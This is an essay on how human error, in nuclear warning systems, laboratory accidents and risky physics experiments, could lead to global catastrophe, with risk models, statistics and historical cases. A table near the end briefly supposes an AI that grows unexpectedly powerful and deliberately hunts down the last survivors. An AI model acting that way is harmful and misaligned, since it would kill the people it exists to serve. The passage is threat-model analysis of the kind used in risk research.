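A crisis matters so much because less evidence is then needed to conclude that an attack is under way. In effect, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and agreement between any two was enough for high confidence. During a crisis the intelligence already points towards an attack, so a false alarm from one faulty sensor can be enough. NORAD might even treat a sensor that stopped working as evidence of sabotage.

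The time available to resolve an alarm also matters. In the model, the chance that officers have not resolved a first-level alarm before leaders must decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, most likely about 3.5 minutes. With 16 minutes available, only about 1% of alarms remain unresolved. A submarine near the coast can leave almost no time, in which case nearly every alarm remains unresolved.

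Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing different values from the ranges. If leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times, the chance of inadvertent war averaged 2% per year, with a median of 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

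This uncertainty is too wide for us to conclude much from the model alone. If the annual probability stays at 0.02%, the chance of an inadvertent war between now and 2100 is under 2%. At 0.9% per year it is about 49%, and at 7% it is over 99%.

The inputs with the least evidence also strongly affect the result. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch at a false alarm, and the 33% figure comes from a statistical formula that assumes no prior knowledge and adds a single case of restraint. If the true figure in calm times were 1%, the risk in those times would be about thirty times smaller. The crisis figures look high as well. Crises occur in the model at an average rate of about 2.7% a year, so a 1% yearly risk from crises alone implies that roughly one crisis in three would end in a war by mistake. That is possible, but it is a strong claim to base on a range that the modellers chose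 because they had no data.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledged these problems and advised readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values. They thought some inputs were probably too high, especially the chance of a crisis, which they based largely on the Cold War. But they left out many other ways for the system to fail, as well as deliberate attacks, unauthorised launches and every other nuclear power. Their alarm counts were three decades old because NORAD had stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s.

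The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could verify this, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both took their forces off alert half the time without revealing when, it would fall to 0.5%. Ordinary false alarms are also a much greater danger in the model than a terrorist bomb that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. In the calm-times version, the median rate of serious false alarms was about 1% a year from ordinary causes and 0.06% from terrorism. Barrett and colleagues warned that this comparison might understate the danger from terrorists, who could choose when to attack.

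Five years later, Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war between any states. Their model has 14 scenarios, grouped by whether a state knowingly launches the first nuclear strike or wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. For each group, they multiply the yearly rate of dangerous events by the chance that such an event leads to a launch, and add the two results. They listed 60 historical incidents, including the atomic bombings of 1945, to show how often each scenario has begun.

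They then declined to calculate a total, because they thought it would take a lot of guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Someone would have to judge how close each incident came to war, and specialists dispute that. Of the 14 scenarios, three involve deliberate escalation and 11 involve some kind of mistake. Deterrence works by making an attack look unattractive, so it offers less protection against people who think they have already been attacked. The 11 scenarios could still carry less total risk than the other three if they are much rarer.

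Baum and colleagues also describe an earlier estimate by the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who considered only crises like the Cuban missile crisis. He estimated that events that might start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, and that each has a one-in-three chance of becoming a full crisis. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation from there to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war from such a crisis of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The first two figures are based on very few historical events, and the last two are guesses.

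None of these figures is the chance of a global catastrophe, because a mistaken launch might stop after a few weapons or might lead to a large exchange and a worldwide famine.

### Nuclear risk in 2026

Several of the conditions behind the 2013 estimate have worsened. Barrett and colleagues treated crises as rare episodes that last a few weeks, but Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in February 2022, has kept relations with the United States tense for years. Most of that time has not resembled October 1962, so it would be wrong to apply the model's crisis figures to all of it, though it would also be hard to call the period calm.

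In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. Its inspections and data exchanges helped each side interpret what the other was doing, although its limits on weapons did little to prevent false alarms. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other before long-range missile tests, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to that agreement. As the Norwegian rocket incident showed, such notices help only if they reach radar operators.

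In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radars, including one at Armavir in the south. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of Russian doctrine under which, in a crisis, an attack on key parts of the warning system could be grounds for a first strike. Russia did not launch one. But a damaged radar also leaves officers with one fewer way to check whether a satellite warning is false.

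Artificial intelligence could affect the same checks. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This still allows AI in the steps before that decision, such as sorting sensor data and advising commanders. Better software might resolve alarms faster, giving leaders more time. It might also merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment. An error in that assessment would be harder to catch than the one in 1979, when people could still compare the faulty display with separate sensors.

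Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a deep bunker launch a retaliatory strike if they lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions. By contrast, after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that more were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action.

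### What has escaped from laboratories

Unlike nuclear accidents, biological accidents have already killed members of the public several times. The largest probable case is the influenza epidemic of 1977. An H1N1 virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world, mostly among people under about 25. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, although influenza viruses normally change every year. Someone had most likely kept the virus in a freezer, and older people were probably still immune from their first exposure to it.

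It is less clear how the 1977 H1N1 virus got out of the freezer. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), considered a vaccine trial that went wrong more likely than an escape from a laboratory. Either would be a human error, but better laboratory containment would have prevented only the escape. The epidemic was fairly mild for an influenza pandemic, largely because many people were already immune.

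In April 1979, anthrax spores drifted from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Ken Alibek, a former head of the Soviet weapons programme's scientific work, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak did not spread beyond the people and animals that had breathed in the spores.

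The SARS virus had that ability. It killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and after the epidemic ended it escaped from laboratories in three places. A student in Singapore caught it in August 2003 from a contaminated sample of another virus, and a researcher in Taiwan caught it that December while cleaning up a spill. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing in 2004, researchers worked with virus they wrongly believed they had inactivated. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The outbreak reached nine known cases before contact tracing and quarantine ended it. People with SARS usually infect others only once they are visibly ill, which made the disease much easier to stop than Covid-19.

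In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through the drains at Pirbright in England. A government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer both worked with the virus there and shared old pipes, which they had discussed replacing for years without finding the money. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil and that vehicles from building work had carried it to farms. Animals on eight farms caught the disease. Foot-and-mouth hardly ever infects people, so the damage was economic.

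David Manheim and Gregory Lewis, in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2021), collected 71 events from academic papers, policy reports and less accessible sources. They included deliberate releases as well as accidents, and exposures as well as infections, but left out people who caught a disease while treating patients in natural outbreaks. Their list shows what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, because many incidents never become public.

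Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), searched journal articles and media reports and found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Half of the infections came from a single type of salmonella. They separately counted 16 cases in which a germ escaped from a laboratory, including three each of anthrax, SARS and polio. They warned that public reports give a biased picture and called for a formal worldwide reporting system.

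Very few known accidents caused infections that spread widely among people. Of the laboratory incidents described above, only the one in Beijing led to infections that spread from the first cases to other people, unless the 1977 virus also came from a laboratory. A smallpox escape in Birmingham, England, in 1978 killed the photographer Janet Parker and infected her mother, who survived. But an accident can harm many people even if the disease doesn't spread from person to person. In 2019, a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and bacteria in its exhaust gave more than 10,000 people brucellosis, which people seldom pass to one another.

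The properties of the germ did as much to limit these accidents as any safety measure. Anthrax and brucellosis barely spread between people, doctors had time to isolate SARS patients, and the population was already partly immune to the 1977 influenza. A catastrophe would require a germ that was both deadly and able to spread widely before anyone noticed. That combination is rare in nature, which is reassuring about most laboratories but much less so about research that makes dangerous viruses more contagious. Neither count includes the number of laboratories or hours of work, so neither provides a probability per laboratory per year.

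### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that operators have no time to recover. When a system has both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into a large one. Perrow thought that such accidents, even if rare, arise from the structure of the system, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity.

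A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more hopeful. They studied how people on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at electricity companies did such dangerous work with so few disasters. Their explanation, which became known as high-reliability theory, was that leaders put safety first, several people or devices check each important step, junior staff have the authority to stop an operation, and everyone trains constantly and learns from mistakes.

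Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This case favoured the more optimistic theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion. If Perrow's theory held even there, it would deserve to be taken seriously elsewhere.

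Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the signal set off the wrong siren, which was the takeoff signal for nuclear-armed aircraft. The planes were heading for the runway before anyone corrected the mistake. The danger arose only because of the alarm, which was itself a safety measure.

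Backups were also less independent than they looked. In November 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with its early-warning radar in Greenland and with NORAD at the same moment. This looked like an attack, so crews prepared to take off. The cause was a single failed telephone switch in Colorado that both lines ran through. Because of common-mode failures like this one, multiplying the chances of separate failures can make a system look much safer than it is.

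Sagan also doubted that the organisations had learned enough. Officials blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a tape and a chip rather than on the design of the warning system. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD took steps to keep test data out of live operations, and GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, thought in 1981 that this should prevent a repeat. By then the faulty chip had already caused new alarms in a different way. GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that repairs had cost over $16 million. GAO found that the system still produced false reports after the repairs.

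High-reliability theorists can read the same events differently. None of the alarms started a war, and people did learn something, since NORAD launched fighters during the November 1979 alarm but not in June 1980. La Porte also objected that the two theories were less opposed than Sagan had made them seem. An organisation can make frequent errors and still be very good at catching them.

Sagan has the stronger argument about errors, which kept occurring in new forms despite great efforts to prevent them. The argument about catastrophes is unsettled, because the last barrier held in every case he cites. Those cases do show that the barriers were fewer and less independent than officials believed.

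Perrow's distinction also helps to explain the laboratory record. Most laboratories are less tightly coupled than missile forces. Someone who catches SARS takes days to fall ill, and doctors then have time to trace contacts, whereas Brzezinski had minutes. A virus that spread before symptoms appeared would leave doctors much less time. Secrecy is also damaging because it keeps other laboratories from learning from an accident. The Soviet authorities hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for thirteen years, until 1992.

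### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees's bet with Pinker was meant to test the fear of biological error and terror against actual events. Covid-19 easily met its condition of a million casualties within six months, since countries reported more than a million deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But a natural pandemic would not count, and it is still unknown whether someone's mistake started this one.

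The evidence since their joint 2021 article has not settled where COVID-19 came from, and American intelligence agencies disagree. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence. The CIA joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence. Other agencies leaned towards natural infection from animals. In June 2025, an expert group that advises the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information the group had requested.

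If Rees won the bet, the record of laboratory accidents would change greatly. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021, so a single mistake would have killed far more people than all other known laboratory accidents together. Those deaths still amount to only about 0.2% of humanity, one-fiftieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. A win for Pinker would change much less, because both an optimist and a moderate pessimist would expect one period without a disaster of that size. The bet remains unsettled, and settling it would probably require early patient data and laboratory records from Wuhan that outside investigators have never seen.

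## How far can a clean record, or a reassuring calculation, be trusted?

No state with nuclear weapons has used them on another since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, though such states have sometimes fought each other, as India and Pakistan did in 1999. Optimists take this as evidence that the danger is small. Scientists who plan a new kind of experiment have no such record, so they usually offer a calculation instead. Both the record and the calculation are some evidence of safety, but often much weaker evidence than they seem.

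### What 77 quiet years rule out

If the chance of nuclear war, p, is the same every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, then the chance of 77 years without a war is (1 − p)^77. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/77, or 3.9%. At any higher yearly risk, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3.9% the 95% upper bound. It is a ceiling rather than an estimate, because any lower risk fits the record better.

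Laplace's rule of succession turns the same record into an estimate. It adds one to the number of wars and two to the number of years, then divides the first total by the second, which gives 1/79, or 1.3% a year. The rule assumes that before 1949 every value of p from 0% to 100% was equally likely. That is an odd assumption, since it means an even chance that the yearly risk was above 50%. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves the estimate to 0.6%.

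| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 52% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 95% |

The clean record is strong evidence against very high risks, but it hardly distinguishes moderate risks from tiny ones. A 1% annual risk is a million times greater than one in 100 million, yet a clean record is only about twice as likely under the smaller risk. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman uses the same two figures to show why the difference matters. He would accept the smaller risk, which is comparable to that of an extinction-causing asteroid. At 1% a year, roughly his own estimate, a nuclear war would probably occur within the lifetime of a child born today.

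Hellman learns more from the record by looking at near misses. He compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means peace. A coin that always lands flat on tails is more reassuring than one that sometimes teeters on its edge first, as it did in 1962. Counting only crashes would also have missed the danger to Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, a piece of a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank.

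Near misses in politics are harder to quantify. In 1999, a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, because one of the two men thought the risk worth taking. A sample of two generals is too small to support much confidence in that figure, but the incident is still evidence that the risk was not negligible.

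The assumption of a constant risk is also plainly false for the past. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. He assumes a constant rate anyway, because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. Because the risk varied, the 3.9% ceiling applies only to the average over the whole period, not to the risk in 2026.

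### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Records of survival are also biased, because nobody is left to record an extinction. Anyone who looks back on human history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous that history was. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises when the evidence people can collect depends on their being there to collect it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the worst dangers because they can only look back on a past they survived. To adapt the paper's example, suppose that people live on 1,000 planets, that each planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption over a million years, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. At the end, 550 planets still have people: 500 that had no eruption and 50 where people survived one. Only one in 11 of these populations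 will find an eruption in its past, although the true chance was one in two, so the survivors' records understate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

The bias is much weaker for less deadly events. If people had a 90% chance of surviving each eruption, 47% of the surviving populations would find one in their past, which is close to the true 50%. If eruptions always killed everyone, no surviving population would find any. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, so the bias affects the 77-year record less. It affects the record of near misses least, because they kill few people or none.

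Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out half of the evidence. The factor of 5.5 answers the question of what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the true chance is 50%. Real people have the opposite problem, because they know what they have found and want to work out the chance. Suppose that a planet goes through n periods with k eruptions, and that people survive them all. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of any particular history of this kind is:

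P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The value of P that makes this history most likely is k/n, the observed frequency. Q doesn't affect that value, however deadly the eruptions are.

Long survival is evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 planets each went through ten periods as dangerous as the one in the example, while another 1,000 had no eruptions. People would remain on only two or three planets in the first group and on all of those in the second. Someone who knew only that they lived on one of the populated planets should be confident that it was a safe one. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

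The argument is harder when the unknown danger is a law of nature, because then either every planet is safe or none is. Some philosophers think that survivors learn nothing about such a law from their own survival, since they would find themselves alive in either case. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could treat the Earth's long survival as evidence, and he argues that people on Earth can too, because they know everything relevant that she knows. He concedes that a full analysis depends on choices about probability that philosophers still dispute. For volcanoes and asteroids, though, his case is the stronger one, and people can also check for bias with evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids.

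If the bias is real, human error may also be more dangerous. Turchin (*A Pin and a Balloon*, 2022) suggests that humanity would then be more likely to live in a world where some natural catastrophe is long overdue and a surprisingly small human action could set it off. This is speculative, and it has no basis if Thomas is right.

### Natural extinction has a ceiling, but new technology does not

Humanity has survived natural hazards for much longer than it has had nuclear weapons. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate the risk of natural extinction. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider it almost certain that the true risk is lower. At a yearly risk of one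 in 87,000, the chance of surviving would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably below one in 87,000 too. Based on the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo*, it is probably below one in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether selection effects could have misled them. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language and science, in which case only a species with a long past could study its own survival. In their simplest model, this raised the ceilings by less than a factor of two. If the yearly risk of extinction had been very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so unusually early, and so would have short histories. The bias became severe only when the model made it virtually impossible to develop language and science early, an assumption they found implausible. The ceilings also fit the extinction rates of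 other mammals and the survival of *Homo erectus* for more than 1.7 million years. Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary, so both sides of the dispute can accept the ceilings.

If the chance of natural extinction is one in 87,000 a year, the chance by the end of 2100 is less than 0.1%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from all causes by then. Anyone who accepts both figures must attribute more than nine-tenths of the risk to human activity.

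No similar ceiling exists for dangers that our ancestors never faced. By the standard that makes it nearly certain that natural risk is below one in 14,000 a year, the record since 1949 shows only that the risk of nuclear war is below about 16% a year. If people have used a technology for five years without disaster, we can say with the usual 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 45%. Superintelligence has no record. Some dangers are partly natural and partly human, and the natural ceiling doesn't cover the part that people have added. A disease that once died out in a single valley can now travel by plane, and a government might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack.

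### Trinity, Castle Bravo and the colliders

When there is no useful record, scientists have to rely on theory. Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, some physicists feared that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument against this in a 1946 report. The physicist Adrian Kent finds their reasoning convincing in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). The three mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but gave no figure for the risk.

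In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Kent infers that Compton still regarded a real risk of that size as just about acceptable. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

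Scientists from the same laboratory predicted that Castle Bravo, the 1954 test that Bostrom uses as a warning, would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the scientists understood the general theory. The scientists' mistake was in how their model treated lithium, and they made it in a hard science with a lot at stake.

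A later fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars, and used this to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

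One group put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life at no more than 2 in 100 million in its main bound. Kent multiplied this by the world's population of about 6 billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gives up to 60,000. Kent argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. A leading member of the first group called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replies that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same average number of lives, because people are normally averse to risk. He also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste and concluded that a consistent policy would require the risk of killing everyone to be far below one in a million billion per year.

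The true risk can be far below an upper bound, and Kent accepts that it was zero if current physics is right. He objects to how the physicists presented their bounds. The first version of the second group's paper described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the group removed them and relied on its theoretical arguments instead. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as he knew Brookhaven never asked for a new decision.

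### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues offer a general rule for such cases. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. The probability of each combination is the chance that the argument is in that state, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Adding the two gives:

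P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

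The risk is now just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic figure for P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. A flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The first group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each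 step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

The RHIC case may also have contained a real flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival proves little if nobody could have observed its destruction. They used the ages of planets to derive a new bound on the risk that avoided this problem. Ord and colleagues count this as an error that experts missed while the collider ran for five years. If Thomas is right about selection effects, the original reasoning was sound on this point. Either way, able people disagree about whether a key step was valid, which alone makes it hard to claim a one-in-a-billion risk with confidence.

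The rule's own weakness is that P(X|not A) is usually little better than a guess. If it were one in a million in the example instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. One way to estimate it is to ask how worried a well-informed person would be if nobody had written the safety argument.

Independent arguments can reduce the risk because the danger remains only if all of them fail. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth and other bodies would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. And if black holes were both stable and neutral, any kind that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance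 of failure, would all fail only once in a billion cases. The collider arguments share some of their physics, however, so a single error could defeat more than one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a talk of a probability below 10^−40, but no chain of human reasoning is nearly that reliable.

An error could also mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. But when the claimed risk is already close to zero, it can't be much lower, so allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate. If a model instead gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, allowing for error should usually lower the estimate. Similarly, Sotos's results become less alarming if individuals may never have the means to end civilisation.

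### Does the rule forbid everything?

Critics say that this reasoning might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, and that keeping hold of it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. With the colliders, physicists had described specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and not running the machine would have avoided them.

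This reply works for pencils, but it depends on judging which mechanisms are plausible, and people judge that with the same fallible theories. Kent accepts that a collider might lead to an unexpected discovery that saves many lives, and that even a small chance of this counts against a very strict limit. Seth Baum's "great downside dilemma" is whether a large benefit can justify a small risk of total ruin. Kent also admits that strict limits would delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but he doubts that they would halt progress. He thinks more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk. He would reconsider the limits if they proved impossible to apply consistently.

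The objection is much weaker when the claimed risk is large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls it "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody uses a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost any demand. The paper rejects the comparison with AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed can raise a one-in-a-billion risk a thousandfold, but it barely changes an estimate of 5%.

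## Would civilisation survive a single failure?

Many optimists accept that people make mistakes and that safety arguments contain errors, but they doubt that any one failure could bring down a civilisation of more than 8 billion people. Their argument is about what happens after something goes wrong, so it could be right even if accidents are common.

### The case for robustness

Most failures stay local, as the leaks at Sverdlovsk and Pirbright did. When an error begins to spread, a separate safeguard often stops it, as the ground radars did in 1983 and the contact tracers did in Beijing in 2004. Disasters also give people a strong reason to change what they do. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Rees calls science "our salvation" in the Covid-19 pandemic. Doctors were vaccinating people within a year of the first reports of the disease.

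Societies have recovered from much worse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. Kingdoms, universities and trade routes outlasted it, surviving labourers earned higher wages, and the population recovered within about two centuries. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, about 3% of humanity, but by the mid-1950s West Germany and Japan were producing more than they had before it. Part of Hiroshima's tram network was running again three days after the atomic bomb.

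These recoveries are real evidence, but they all happened while part of the world was undamaged. The Black Death never reached the Americas, and the United States came out of the war richer and helped pay for rebuilding elsewhere. Nobody could send help from outside after a worldwide disaster. Most survivors of the Black Death also knew how to grow their own food, unlike most people in rich countries today.

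### Three barriers between an accident and extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three stages. A disaster has to start, although people try to prevent it. It has to grow to a global scale, although people respond to it. Finally, it has to kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. The chance of extinction from a particular danger is:

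p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a false alarm leads to a nuclear launch by 2100, a 20% chance that such a launch grows into a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction.

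p = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0002

The chance of extinction is one in 5,000, which is 500 times lower than the chance of the accident. But the chance of a global catastrophe is 10% × 20%, or one in 50. Halving e would halve the chance of extinction without changing the chance of mass death. Halving c or g would reduce both.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify disasters by how they get past each barrier. The table puts four of their examples into plain words.

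| Disaster | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it reaches the last survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war | By accident | A few decisions release many weapons | Smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail |
| A conventional war turns nuclear | On purpose | A few decisions release many weapons | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the rest |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | On purpose | The virus passes from person to person | People carry it wherever they go |
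| An AI learns much faster than its makers expected | Nobody foresaw the danger | One advance makes the AI very powerful | The AI sets out to kill them |

The last column shows why extinction is so difficult to cause. A virus would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples before they could shut themselves off. Smoke spreads everywhere, but it thins over the years, and some places stay warmer than others. The AI in the last row is the only one of these threats that would deliberately search for everyone.

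### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war in a few countries could kill people everywhere. Burning cities could send soot too high for rain to wash out, and it would dim the sun for years. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led the most complete study of the resulting famine. In the study's worst case, which Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported in August 2022, 5 billion people come to the brink of death.

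Xia and her colleagues used a climate model to calculate how six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would affect sunlight, temperature and rainfall. They entered the results into a model of maize, rice, wheat and soybean harvests and another of ocean fishing, then worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat everything in storage during the first year.

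| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 smaller weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

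The famine figures are based on the 2010 population of the countries in the study, 6.7 billion. They also depend on people eating half of the grain that livestock would otherwise get, and on each country giving as many people as possible just enough to live on and the others nothing. On these assumptions, 250 of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could cause a global catastrophe in which nearly all the deaths would be from hunger.

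In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8°C, and crops provide about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. There is still food for about 1.4 billion people. Australia does best because its wheat holds up in the colder climate, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

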